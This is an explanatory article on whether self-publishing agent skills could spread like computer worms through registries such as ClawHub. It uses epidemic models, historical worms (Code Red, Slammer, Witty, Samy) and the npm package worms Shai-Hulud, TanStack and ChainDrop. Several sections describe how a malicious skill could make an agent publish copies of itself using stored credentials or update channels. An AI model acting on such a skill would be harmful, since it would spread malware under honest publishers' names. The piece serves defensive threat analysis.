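# Could self-publishing agent skills spread like computer worms through shared registries?

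## What skills, registries and worms are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and acts through tools, such as a shell (a command line), files, a web browser or messaging. A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability, such as querying a particular company's database. Thousands of people publish skills in registries, which are shared catalogues that anyone can download from. Some agents can publish there too, so a skill might cause the agents that install it to publish more copies, which other agents would then install. Computer worms spread in a similar way, using each machine they reach to get to the next.

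Much of the research on skills concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. Its GitHub page advertises it as "your own personal AI assistant". By April 2026 it had 359,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like in order to bookmark them. OpenClaw's public registry is ClawHub.

### What a skill contains and how an agent uses it

The skill format is an open standard that many agents share. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, followed by instructions in ordinary text. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and other files.

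When a session starts, OpenClaw lists each installed skill's name, description and location in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any message from the user. Each entry takes up about 24 tokens plus the length of those fields, according to OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation page. If a task seems to match a description, the model opens that skill's full SKILL.md. It reads the skill's scripts and reference documents only when the instructions in SKILL.md refer to them. An installed skill can therefore go unused for months because the model never judges it relevant.

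A skill has no privileges of its own. Its instructions may direct an agent to run bundled scripts or call other tools, and Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, note that the agent then acts with whatever access it already has. An agent with an unrestricted shell can do roughly everything its owner's user account can. An owner can limit which skills an agent sees, but OpenClaw sets no such limit by default and warns that the limit does not restrict the shell. Restricting the shell requires other measures, such as a sandbox (an environment isolated from the host machine), a separate user account, or rules about which commands may run. Some skills also need secrets, such as the key to a paid service. OpenClaw places these in the environment of the host process while the agent works, but not inside a sandbox. It advises users to treat third-party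 skills as "untrusted code" and to read them before enabling them.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills for signs of twelve privileged capabilities, such as reading credentials or deleting files. They found signs of at least one in 85% of the skills, of shell use in 58% and of network use in 57%. Their detector matched word patterns, so these are the shares of skills that mention a capability, and what a skill can do also depends on the machine it runs on. A skill would need shell and network access to publish anything, but both are mentioned so often that needing them does not make a skill stand out.

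### Registries and marketplaces

A user or an agent can use OpenClaw's commands to search ClawHub, install a skill and later update every installed skill at once. By default, a skill is installed in a single agent's workspace, but an option places it in a folder that all agents on the machine can see. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* explains that each publication creates a new version that cannot change afterwards, while labels such as "latest" move to newer versions. OpenClaw records where each skill came from so that a later update can find the same listing. After an update, an owner who carefully read the first version may therefore be running instructions that nobody in the household or firm has read. By default, OpenClaw watches its skill folders, so a changed SKILL.md takes effect on the agent's next turn.

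ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings on 20 March 2026 to 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July, according to Xiong and Zhang. New listings peaked in March, but the registry kept growing, and Yang, Ying and colleagues crawled 85,130 skills for their November 2026 paper. Listings in the June count had 62.3 million downloads in total. The top 10% of listings had 47% of these and the top 1% had 21%, while the median listing had 515 downloads. Downloads are a weak sign of use, since one machine can download a skill many times and never load it.

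Other catalogues serve coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's behalf. The company Vercel runs skills.sh, whose users work with agents such as Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini. In September 2026 Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* listed 1,522,971 skills. The most popular, "find-skills", had 3.5 million installs. Another directory, SkillsMP, indexes more than four million skill files. These totals overlap and overstate the number of distinct skills, because some repositories re-host large collections of other people's work. *@skills* (2026), which describes that practice, also counts official skills from the providers of well-known services, including 138 from Amazon's cloud division AWS and 92 from Google.

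Anthropic's Claude Code has marketplaces for plugins, which are bundles that can contain skills, commands, connections to servers and hooks (actions that run automatically at set moments). The official marketplace is available as soon as Claude Code starts. Anthropic compares adding another marketplace to adding an app store, because the user still chooses what to install from it. Within a session, the install command first opens a details page where, Anthropic says, the user can review what the plugin would add. Anyone can set up a marketplace by pushing its files to GitHub or a similar host, and Anthropic tells owners to push updates to the same place. According to *Discover and Install Plugins*, an outside site's notes on Claude Code, automatic updates are on by default for official marketplaces and off for all others.

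Developers also share skills without a registry. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how skills reach engineers at Transurban, an Australian toll-road company where two of the researchers work. Some come from public marketplaces, some come inside open-source repositories that developers clone to start a project, and engineers copy others from one internal repository to another. The researchers write that the engineers trust all of these files as they would trust the project's source code, although the files rarely go through code review or dependency scanning.

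### Who can publish, and how an agent gets the means

Almost anyone can publish on ClawHub. Publishers need a GitHub account of a minimum age, which OpenClaw set at one week in the spring of 2026, though its current documentation gives no number. The registry runs automated checks on uploads, and moderators can hide a listing or ban an account. Most publishers list few skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) covers 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers on ClawHub and SkillsMP, a sample that leaves out both the most popular skills and the unused ones. The largest publisher had 266 listings in the sample, but the median publisher had one, so a first upload from an unknown account is not unusual.

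Users can install skills from ClawHub without logging in, but publishing requires a login. Logging in produces a publishing credential, meaning a token, key or login that lets its holder upload or update entries. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, the registry's official overview, the owner installs a separate command-line program and logs in, and the program stores a token on the machine. Anything that runs under the owner's user account and can reach that token can then publish in the owner's name. This includes an agent with a shell on the same machine, but not an agent in a sandbox without the token.

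An agent often holds a publishing credential only because its owner once logged in on the same computer. Other owners deliberately have their agents publish skills. One skill on ClawHub, the "ClawHub Publishing Workflow" from Hybrid Labs, gives an agent instructions for publishing skills singly or in batches. It had only 98 downloads, and ClawHub's scan marked it as suspicious, in part because its description omitted the token and programs it relied on. The scan still found the instructions coherent for a publishing tool. Agents also write skills. OpenClaw has a feature that lets the agent draft a new skill from work it has done, for the owner to approve.

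On skills.sh and in Claude Code's marketplaces, the equivalent credential is permission to push changes to a code repository. Many coding agents already have that permission because pushing code is part of their work.

### Worms, viruses and trojans

A worm is a program that spreads copies of itself from host to host without further action by its author. The idea goes back at least to Creeper, an experimental 1971 program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. A computer virus also copies itself, but it inserts its code into another program and runs when that program runs. A trojan is a harmful program disguised as a useful one, and it doesn't have to copy itself.

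A skill that republishes itself fits these categories a little awkwardly. It resembles a virus because it cannot run without an agent to read it, but it resembles a worm because it is a complete package that doesn't need to insert itself into another skill. A person may have to approve the installation, but this matters little to the classification. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 spread to new computers only when people opened an e-mail attachment, and it is still usually classed as a worm. The important feature is that the copying continues after the first upload without further action by the author.

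Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. With a skill, the mistake is less clear-cut, because the owner installed the skill so that the agent would follow it. A malicious skill may contain hidden instructions of this kind, or it may just contain a harmful script. Either could be used in a trojan or a worm, so neither one shows whether the skill spreads.

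People often run together three cases that behave very differently.

In the ClawHavoc campaign, which came to light in February 2026, attackers placed hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. Such skills are trojans. If one of them infects a thousand agents, every agent got it from the attacker's own upload, and none passed it on. Its popularity may attract more users, since directories such as skills.sh rank skills by installs, but the infected agents contribute only by adding to the install count. Once the registry removes the listing, new infections from it end.

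**A skill can urge agents to recommend it.** An infected agent tells other agents about the skill, perhaps in a message to a colleague's agent or a post on a forum, and some of them install it. Each infection can then cause more, so the skill can reproduce without a publishing credential. But all the recommendations lead to one listing, so the registry can stop the spread by removing that listing.

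A **self-publishing skill** makes an agent that installs it publish further copies. These can be new listings, new versions of skills the agent's owner already maintains, or files in a repository that other people clone. The skill can reproduce only through agents that hold a publishing credential. Because the copies don't depend on the author's original upload, moderators who delete the original still have to find the copies, which may be published under the names of honest publishers.

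A skill can behave like a worm only if agents recommend or republish it. Counting malicious listings or their downloads cannot show that such skills exist, because one attacker with many accounts can produce the same counts by hand.

### The reproduction number and the generation time

Researchers borrow two quantities from epidemiology to judge whether something like this will spread. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects. The effective reproduction number also accounts for hosts that are already immune and controls already in place. For skills, a host is an agent, and it makes sense to call the agent infected once it has loaded the skill and acted on it, so a copy that no model opens infects no agent. An ordinary trojan has an R of zero, however many agents install it, because it doesn't spread from one agent to another by itself.

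Suppose that eight agents carry a skill that can reproduce. The number of new infections in each later generation depends on R as follows.

| Generation | New infections if R = 2 | New infections if R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 |
| First | 16 | 4 |
| Second | 32 | 2 |
| Third | 64 | 1 |
| Total so far | 120 | 15 |

At R = 2, each generation is twice the size of the one before, so an outbreak that starts with eight infections would add 8,192 in the tenth generation if vulnerable agents had not begun to run out. At R = 0.5, the outbreak is nearly over by the third generation, and all later generations together would add one more infection on average. The dividing line is R = 1, where each infected agent infects one other on average. Below that, a skill can still do damage, particularly if its author starts with thousands of infections instead of eight, but the spread dies out without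 further uploads.

How fast a worm spreads depends on its generation time as well as R. The generation time is the time from a host's infection to the infections it causes. With R = 2 and a generation time of one hour, the three generations in the table take three hours. If the generation time is one week, they take three weeks, and moderators have far longer to notice. Worms that attack computers directly over a network can have generation times of seconds or minutes. A self-publishing skill can't spread until another agent finds the copy, installs it and has a reason to load it, or until an agent with an older version of the skill fetches an update.

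## How fast Internet worms spread, and the equations that describe it

The fastest worms on record spread by scanning. Each infected computer picked Internet addresses at random and attacked whatever it found there, without human help. A skill cannot spread this way, but researchers measured the scanning worms closely, and a short equation describes their spread well enough to show what makes a worm spread fast or die out.

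### A worm that scans at random

Suppose that N computers have the flaw that a worm exploits, and that the worm has already infected I of them. Each infected computer sends p probes an hour and picks each target at random from A possible addresses. IPv4, the addressing system that these worms scanned, has 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion. Of these, N − I belong to vulnerable computers that the worm has not yet reached, so each probe has a chance of (N − I)/A of causing a new infection. Together the infected computers send pI probes an hour, and infections therefore grow at the rate

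dI/dt = pI(N − I)/A

It is easier to work with a = I/N, the infected share of the vulnerable computers. Dividing both sides by N gives the logistic equation:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a), where K = pN/A

K is the number of computers that one infected computer infects per hour at the start, when nearly all vulnerable computers are still uninfected. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) used the equation in this form to describe the Code Red worm, and *On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies* (Zou, Towsley and Gong, 2006) derived K from the scan rate as above.

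To solve the equation, put everything involving a on one side, which gives da/[a(1 − a)] = K dt. The left side splits into da/a + da/(1 − a), and integrating both sides gives

ln[a/(1 − a)] = K(t − h)

where h is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable computers. Solving for a then gives

a = 1/(1 + exp(−K(t − h)))

The infected share, a, follows an S-shaped curve. Early on, 1 − a is close to 1, so the infected share grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2/K hours, or about 0.69A/(pN). The doubling time halves if the worm scans twice as fast or if there are twice as many vulnerable computers. Later the curve flattens because most of the vulnerable computers that the worm probes are already infected.

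A worm that starts on I₀ computers needs about ln(N/I₀)/K hours to reach half of its potential victims, so starting on ten times as many computers shortens that time by only 2.3/K hours.

### Fitting the equation to Code Red

Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server software, in July 2001. A bug in the first version made every copy generate the same supposedly random list of addresses, so newly infected machines tried addresses that others had already tried, and the worm never spread far. A corrected version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown in *Code-Red*. The two versions had nearly the same code, and the main difference was that copies of the second searched independently, as the equation assumes.

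To fit the solution above to an outbreak, one can plot ln[a/(1 − a)] against time. If the equation holds, the plot is a straight line with slope K that crosses zero at h. Moore and colleagues compared their counts with a curve that had N = 360,000, K = 1.6 per hour and h = 16:00 UTC. With these values the equation gives about 24 infected computers at 10:00, 600 at noon, 14,000 at 14:00, 180,000 at 16:00 and 346,000 at 18:00. The curve is steepest at the halfway point, where new infections arrive at KN/4, or 2,400 a minute. The measured rate peaked at just over 2,000 a minute, which is a good fit for an equation with three adjustable numbers, although a gap in the monitoring data began at about that time.

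Staniford and colleagues estimated K = 1.8 from the probes arriving at one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service. They preferred probes to a count of infected addresses because a newly infected computer takes a while to probe any particular site, so the count lags behind the outbreak.

K can also be calculated from the worm's properties. Zou and colleagues used a scan rate of 358 probes a minute and 360,000 vulnerable computers, which gives K = 358 × 60 × 360,000/2³², or 1.8 per hour. The agreement depends heavily on the scan rate. Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11 probes a second, which would make K about 3.3. Part of the discrepancy may come from N, the number of vulnerable computers. When the worm returned in August, the number of active infected machines rose and fell with the working day, so many of the vulnerable computers were probably switched off at any given time.

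The August outbreak also shows the limits of using K to estimate N. The same code spread at K = 0.7, and Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable systems had fallen to less than 40% of July's. But when Moore and colleagues surveyed machines infected in July, they found that only about 32% had been patched before the worm returned. Patching alone therefore does not explain the slower growth, and filters that networks had installed since July may have contributed.

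### Removal and the threshold

In the logistic equation an infected computer stays infectious forever, so every worm eventually reaches every vulnerable computer. A model in which worms can die out needs a way for hosts to leave the outbreak. The standard one is the SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927 for human epidemics. It sorts hosts into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and removed, where removed hosts can neither catch nor pass on the infection. If β = p/A is the rate at which one infectious host infects each susceptible one, and a share γ of the infectious hosts drops out per hour, then

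dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

An infected host stays infectious for 1/γ hours on average and infects βS others per hour, so the reproduction number is R = βS/γ. By the second equation, I grows only while R is above 1. At the start, S is about N and βN equals K, so R is about K/γ.

To keep R below 1, defenders must therefore end the average infection in less than 1/K hours. For Code Red, with K at 1.8, that is 33 minutes. An infected computer sending 358 probes a minute sends about 11,900 in that time, the average number needed to hit one of 360,000 computers among 4.3 billion addresses.

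R also falls as fewer hosts remain susceptible. If R starts at 2, the number of infectious hosts peaks when half the hosts are no longer susceptible, and the outbreak ends after about 80% of hosts have caught the worm. The rest escape infection because too few infectious hosts remain to reach them.

In the SIS model, hosts that recover become susceptible again:

dI/dt = βI(N − I) − γI

If R starts above 1 in this model, the infection never ends and settles at a share of 1 − 1/R of all hosts, which is half of them for R = 2. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) considers the model unsuitable for a single worm, since people who clean a computer usually also make it immune. Code Red was a partial exception because it was stored only in memory, so a reboot removed it but left the flaw in place. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon,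 2001) reports that many computers were reinfected while their owners were trying to patch them, and that even Microsoft's update site was infected. Deleting a malicious skill resembles such a reboot, because it doesn't stop the agent from installing another copy under a different name.

All these equations treat an outbreak as a smooth process, which is misleading when only a few hosts are infected. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) instead use a branching process, in which each infected host infects a random number of others. In this model, an outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above 1. With constant rates of infection and removal and R = 2, an outbreak that starts from one host has a 1 in 2 chance of dying out before it takes off, while one that starts from eight hosts has a 1 in 256 chance.

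Chance matters much less after that. Zou and colleagues simulated Code Red 100 times among a million hosts, starting with ten infected ones. The highest and lowest infection curves never differed by more than 0.227% of the population. Rohloff and Basar still warn that a deterministic equation leaves out real variation between outbreaks of similar worms.

### Countermeasures and congestion

In the logistic equation, the number of infectious computers never falls. But Code Red's probes declined over the last few hours of 19 July, before a cutoff built into the worm stopped its spread at midnight UTC. Zou and colleagues explain this decline in a 2002 paper with their two-factor model.

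One factor is human. As news of the worm got around, people cleaned infected computers, but they also patched or shielded healthy ones, which the SIR model leaves out. The other factor is congestion. The worm's probes went to so many unusual addresses that some routers ran out of memory and restarted, which slowed the worm too. The model adds both to the SIR equations:

dS/dt = −βSI − μSJ

dI/dt = βSI − γI

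β = β₀(1 − I/N)ⁿ

J is the number of computers infected so far, including those since cleaned, and μ sets how quickly people protect healthy computers. The term μSJ makes protection spread much as an infection does, because people react to the outbreaks they hear about. The infection rate β starts at β₀ and drops as more infected computers fill the network with traffic. How sharply it drops depends on n, which the researchers set to 3.

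With the values they chose, β₀N is 0.8 and γ is 0.05, so R starts at 16. Even so, growth begins to slow when the worm has reached only about half of the vulnerable computers, and the number of infectious computers soon peaks and declines. They estimated that Code Red had infected roughly 60% of the vulnerable computers online at 19:00 UTC, whereas Staniford and colleagues thought it had found nearly all of them by then.

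The 60% figure is less certain than the general point. Nobody counted the computers that escaped infection, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose the model's parameters to fit the data. They also note that more than 150,000 infected computers had stopped sending probes before the cutoff. Some of these may just have sent their last recorded probe shortly before midnight, since Moore and colleagues, who collected the data, found that most of them stopped in the final hour. But the hourly probe counts had begun to fall before then, a decline the logistic equation cannot produce.

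In their 2006 paper, Zou and colleagues advise modellers to focus on human countermeasures for slow worms and on network congestion for fast ones.

### Morris, Slammer and Witty

The Morris worm of November 1988 has no reliable doubling time because it spread long before anyone had instruments to measure a worm's growth. It entered Unix machines through flaws in common utility programs. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, states that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, when the Internet connected just over 60,000. Random scanning would have been ineffective because so few addresses were in use, so the worm looked for its next targets in information stored on infected machines. It also kept copying itself onto those machines until they slowed to a halt, which made it easy to notice. University experts removed it from most sites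 within two days.

Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply, which limited its speed. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no reply, so an infected computer could send copies as fast as its Internet connection allowed. Early on, this averaged about 4,000 copies a second per computer. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

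Slammer's growth slowed because it used up the network's capacity. After about three minutes, the infected computers were sending 55 million probes a second, or only about 730 from each of 75,000 machines. Network operators began filtering the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but came far too late to prevent infections.

Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses and regarded this as a minimum, because flaws in the worm's random number generator hid some infected computers from their monitors. The logistic equation supports this view, since their estimate of 7 per minute for K requires about 125,000 vulnerable computers if each infected computer sends 4,000 probes a second.

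Witty, in March 2004, attacked firewall and intrusion detection products from a single company, Internet Security Systems. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) puts the number of infected computers at 12,000 at most, far fewer than for Code Red or Slammer. Like Slammer, Witty sent probes as fast as each connection allowed, and it infected nearly all the vulnerable computers in about 45 minutes. Owners of unusual software had tended to think themselves safe from worms because a small N makes K small, but Witty's fast probing offset this. The worm also overwrote random parts of the computers' hard disks. After 12 hours, half of the infected computers had stopped sending probes, and the researchers believe this was mostly because the worm had crashed them.

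Witty destroyed the computers it infected, but this did little to limit its spread. In the model fitted by Zou and colleagues, an infected computer lasted 11 hours on average before crashing. Early in the outbreak, it took only about five minutes to infect another, so R, the average number of computers each one infected, was initially about 134.

| Worm | K | Doubling time (ln 2/K) | Time limit for R below 1 (1/K) |
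|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | 23 to 26 minutes | 33 to 38 minutes |
| Witty | about 12 per hour | 3.4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Slammer | about 7 per minute | 6 seconds | 8.6 seconds |

These doubling times are shorter than those published by Moore and colleagues, who give 8.5 seconds for Slammer and about 37 minutes for Code Red. Both published figures match 1/K, the time in which one infected computer infects one other. In that time the total grows by a factor of about 2.7 rather than doubling, because the earliest new victims also begin to infect others.

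Witty's first seconds did not fit the curve. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected computers within ten seconds, too many for random scanning from a single source, and concluded that the author had started with a list of targets or with machines he already controlled. The Errata Security blog (2014) offers a better explanation. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that monitored all traffic to large blocks of addresses, and a probe to any address in the block infected the sensor. A sensor watching 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to catch the worm as an ordinary computer. The copies of the worm support this account. Each carried leftover bytes from the memory of the machines it had passed through, and all the copies traced back to two first victims. About 80% of the infected computers descended from one machine, which was infected within the first third of a second.

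### How fast a scanning worm could be

Before Slammer appeared, Staniford and colleagues had asked how much faster than Code Red a worm could spread. They noticed that an outbreak is slowest at the beginning. A worm with Code Red's parameters that starts on ten computers takes nearly six hours to infect half of the vulnerable computers, and almost four of those hours pass before it reaches the first 10,000.

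"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time" describes a hypothetical worm that starts with a list of likely victims and whose copies divide up the search instead of repeating each other's work. The paper calls it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about everyone being famous for fifteen minutes. In the paper's simulation, a Warhol worm with a list of 10,000 entries infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. The paper argues that a worm with a complete list could do this in under thirty seconds, far too quickly for people to respond. Slammer soon came close to these speeds without a list.

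The same paper describes a much slower kind of worm, called a contagion worm, that does no scanning. An infected web server infects its visitors' browsers, which then infect other servers they visit. Because the worm travels only along connections that people make anyway, it produces no unusual traffic for a monitor to detect. The researchers thought that such a worm could infect 10 million computers through the file-sharing programs of the day.

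### Samy, a worm inside one company's site

In October 2005, another worm that relied on visitors spread through MySpace, then a leading social network. Its author, Samy Kamkar, hid a small program in his profile page. When a logged-in user viewed the page, the program ran in that user's browser. It sent Kamkar a friend request, added a line to the user's profile calling Kamkar a hero, and copied itself into that profile. The worm then infected anyone who viewed the user's profile in the same way.

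Within about 20 hours the worm had spread to more than a million profiles. That is roughly 20 doublings, or about one an hour on average. This is slower than Code Red but very fast for a worm that spread only when people viewed each other's pages. MySpace had tens of millions of accounts, so most were still uninfected when MySpace stopped the worm by taking the site offline and removing the code.

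Samy resembles a self-publishing skill more closely than any scanning worm does. It infected users when they viewed an infected profile, then used their permissions to publish another copy. MySpace stored every copy on its own servers, so it could end the outbreak without users' help.

### Which assumptions fail for a registry

The logistic equation depends on p, the rate at which an infected host scans for others. Nothing in a registry scans for hosts; agents and their owners decide when to search for a skill, and publishing another copy does not make them search more often. If ten copies of a skill compete for the same searches, they may gain few more installations than one copy would. Growth would then slow long before vulnerable agents ran out. Code Red's first version had a similar weakness because its new copies tried the same addresses as the old ones.

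Updates are an exception, because an agent may fetch a new version of a skill it already has without searching for it. A worm that gets into an established skill would therefore start with a ready-made list of hosts, much like a Warhol worm, but it would spread to them only as fast as agents update.

The equation also assumes that all hosts are equally exposed and equally infectious. This was far from true of Witty's sensors, and it would not be true of skills either. A few popular listings account for much of ClawHub's traffic, so a copy in one of them would reach far more agents than one in a typical listing. Only some infected agents would hold the publishing credential needed to infect others, whereas any computer with Code Red could spread it.

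Nobody could block Slammer across the whole Internet, so thousands of networks had to set up their own filters. A registry's operator receives every uploaded copy before any agent can fetch it, and can delay, compare or delete uploads. But ClawHub's operator has less control than MySpace had, because deleting a listing leaves the skill on every machine that has already installed it, and an agent there may publish it again. The operator also cannot see skills that developers copy between code repositories.

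The threshold at R = 1, and the deadline it sets for ending infections, also apply to worms that don't spread by scanning. Slammer's deadline was 8.6 seconds, which no person could have met. But if an infected agent causes one new infection every two days, R stays below 1 as long as moderators and owners end the average infection in less than two days.

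## Worms that already republish software packages

Since September 2025, several worms have spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, much as a self-publishing skill would. They steal publishing credentials from the machines they infect, publish infected versions of the victims' own packages, and spread when other people install those versions. They do not scan for victims. These worms are the closest real precedent for a skill worm. Although security companies have timed some of their movements to the second, the published counts do not reliably show how fast they spread from host to host.

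### How a package worm spreads

A package is a bundle of code that other programs can use. Most packages depend on others, so installing one may bring in hundreds more from people the developer has never heard of. A package can also contain a script that runs automatically during installation, and the npm worms usually start there. The cycle has four steps:

1. A developer's computer or a build server (a machine that automatically assembles and tests software) installs an infected version, and the worm starts running.
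2. The worm searches the machine for passwords, keys and tokens, including publishing credentials for npm and GitHub.
3. If it finds a credential that works, it looks up the packages that the owner can publish, adds a copy of itself to them and publishes the results as new versions.
4. Other machines install the new versions, often without anyone asking for them, because many projects accept minor updates automatically.

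The packages usually keep working, so their users have no obvious reason to look for a worm.

An infected machine can poison packages only if it holds a usable publishing credential, but one that does can poison hundreds. Build servers are well suited to spreading the worms because they often hold such credentials and install packages all day without supervision. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reports that 23% of the stolen files in the November 2025 wave came from developers' own machines. Nearly all the rest came from build servers and similar systems.

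A self-publishing skill would go through the same cycle, but with a delay at the first step until a model loads it.

### Shai-Hulud, September 2025

Shai-Hulud, the first of these worms, used each npm token it stole to infect up to 20 of the token owner's most popular packages. The first infected packages that researchers know of appeared at 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025. Two days later, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages, including at least 25 that belonged to the security company CrowdStrike.

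The attackers had a supply of credentials to start with, because in late August malicious versions of a development tool called nx had copied victims' tokens into public GitHub repositories. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) treats the worm as a direct consequence of that theft. Wiz found several known nx victims among the owners of the first infected packages, so the outbreak probably had several starting points.

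The attackers also kept restarting the worm. Pandya, van der Zee and Brown (2025), in *Updated and Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Targets CrowdStrike npm Packages*, identified seven versions. The worm could not edit its own code, so each new version must have come from the attackers. The seventh version first appeared in the largest burst, of nearly 100 packages at 01:14 on 16 September, so the attackers started that burst themselves. Older versions also kept appearing. The fifth appeared in ten bursts over 29 hours, and Pandya and colleagues think its copies may have been finding new accounts to spread through.

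By 16 September the worm was finding few new victims. npm was removing infected versions, and the worm could keep spreading only while it found new credentials. Pulsedive's *NPM Compromise* reports that the security company GitGuardian last saw activity at 13:42 that day, about 44 hours after the first infected packages appeared.

### The second wave, November 2025

The second wave began with a weakness in the automated checks of AsyncAPI, an open-source project. Eriksen's *Shai Hulud 2.0* describes how an attacker proposed a code change on 22 November that caused the project's systems to leak a GitHub token. The attacker withdrew the proposal less than three minutes later. At 23:36 UTC the next day, the attackers released an infected AsyncAPI extension on OpenVSX, a registry of add-ons for code editors, and the worm then spread from there to npm.

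CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack* gives times for three of the organisations whose packages carried the worm on 24 November: 03:16 for AsyncAPI, 04:11 for the analytics company PostHog and 05:09 for Postman, which makes tools for software developers. It counts 492 infected packages. A later count by the monitoring company Datadog, cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), reached 796. This version of the worm could destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data, but the paper notes that Datadog's analysis does not show that every infection destroyed files.

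Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* used data the worm had stolen to identify which package had infected each machine, and found that just two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, caused over 60% of infections.

Removing infected versions from the registries stopped most, but not all, of the spread. OpenVSX withdrew the infected version of the AsyncAPI extension, 1.0.1, on 26 November and went back to 1.0.0. Editors that had already installed 1.0.1 kept running it because there was no newer version to install. According to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, this extension caused over 90% of late infections, and the AsyncAPI team released a clean replacement only on 24 December.

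### The waves of spring 2026

The npm malware CanisterWorm became a self-spreading worm in March 2026. Its operator had to supply the original program with stolen tokens, which it used to infect packages. BeyondMachines describes a later variant that searched each new machine for tokens and then launched the spreading program by itself.

The next month, attackers released infected versions of four packages from the software company SAP. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that a package from the customer service company Intercom was infected 29 hours later with credentials stolen in the SAP attack.

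A much larger wave began on 11 May with TanStack, a popular collection of libraries for building websites. The attackers, who started without a stolen credential, planted files that TanStack's release system later loaded, then took the temporary publishing credential that the system created for itself. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, they published 84 infected versions across 42 packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found 373 infected versions of 169 npm packages.

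Outside researchers noticed the infected TanStack versions within about 20 minutes. TanStack then shut down its release systems, and npm removed infected versions across the registry that evening. On 12 May Semgrep counted 403 infected versions of 172 packages and thought the worm was slowing down. Owners normally revoke stolen tokens at once, but this version of the worm deleted the owner's files if it found that a stolen GitHub token no longer worked, so they had to remove the worm first.

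That evening someone published the worm's source code, so later waves may have come from other attackers. On 19 May attackers used one maintainer's account to publish 639 infected versions of 323 packages, mainly @antv charting tools, in about an hour. On 1 June a variant called Miasma appeared in at least 32 packages from Red Hat, the Linux company, after attackers took over an employee's GitHub account.

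### ChainDrop, August 2026

Attackers released the ChainDrop worm on 4 August 2026, after taking over the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv and the Cacheable packages, which programs use to store data. They added the worm to the code and let the projects' own release systems publish it with genuine provenance attestations. keyv alone had over 150 million downloads a week. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) gives a detailed timeline of what followed.

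| First published (UTC) | Packages | Number | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:35 | keyv | 1 | Attackers |
| 09:38 | @thiennq | 1 | Worm |
| 10:09–10:14 | Cacheable packages | 9 | Attackers |
| 10:12 | @hubsync | 1 | Worm |
| 10:19 | @ornikar | 42 | Worm |
| 10:28 | ecto | 1 | Attackers |
| 10:32–10:37 | @arv-bedrock, @deliveroo, @picsart | 9 | Worm |
| 10:39 | @onereach, @or-sdk | 152 | Worm |
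| By 13:20 | Six more namespaces and 26 packages without one | 228 | Worm |

The worm appeared in a second publisher's package just over three minutes after the attackers released the infected keyv, but took another 34 minutes to appear in the next publisher's. One possible reason for the delay is that the infected keyv was a new major version, 6.0.0. Projects that accept minor updates automatically usually don't accept major ones, so most existing users of keyv would not have received it. The Cacheable releases were minor updates, and the worm reached seven more namespaces within about half an hour of the first Cacheable release. If this explanation is right, keyv's 150 million weekly downloads greatly overstate how many machines its infected version could reach.

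The first public warning came at 10:17, and npm began removing infected versions at 10:39. By 18:10 every package that the attackers had infected directly was back to a safe version, but at least two victims of the worm's own spread still offered infected versions. Some users had extra protection because npm 12, the latest major version of npm's installation program, blocks unapproved installation scripts by default, as Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* explains.

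### The recurrences of September and October 2026

In early September the worm from the @antv wave came back, 111 days after its last appearance. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that four packages carrying exactly the same worm appeared within an hour. By then npm was scanning every new version before release, but the scan did not block the worm, even though security companies had known about it for months. It may have survived on a machine that nobody cleaned, or someone may have uploaded an old copy.

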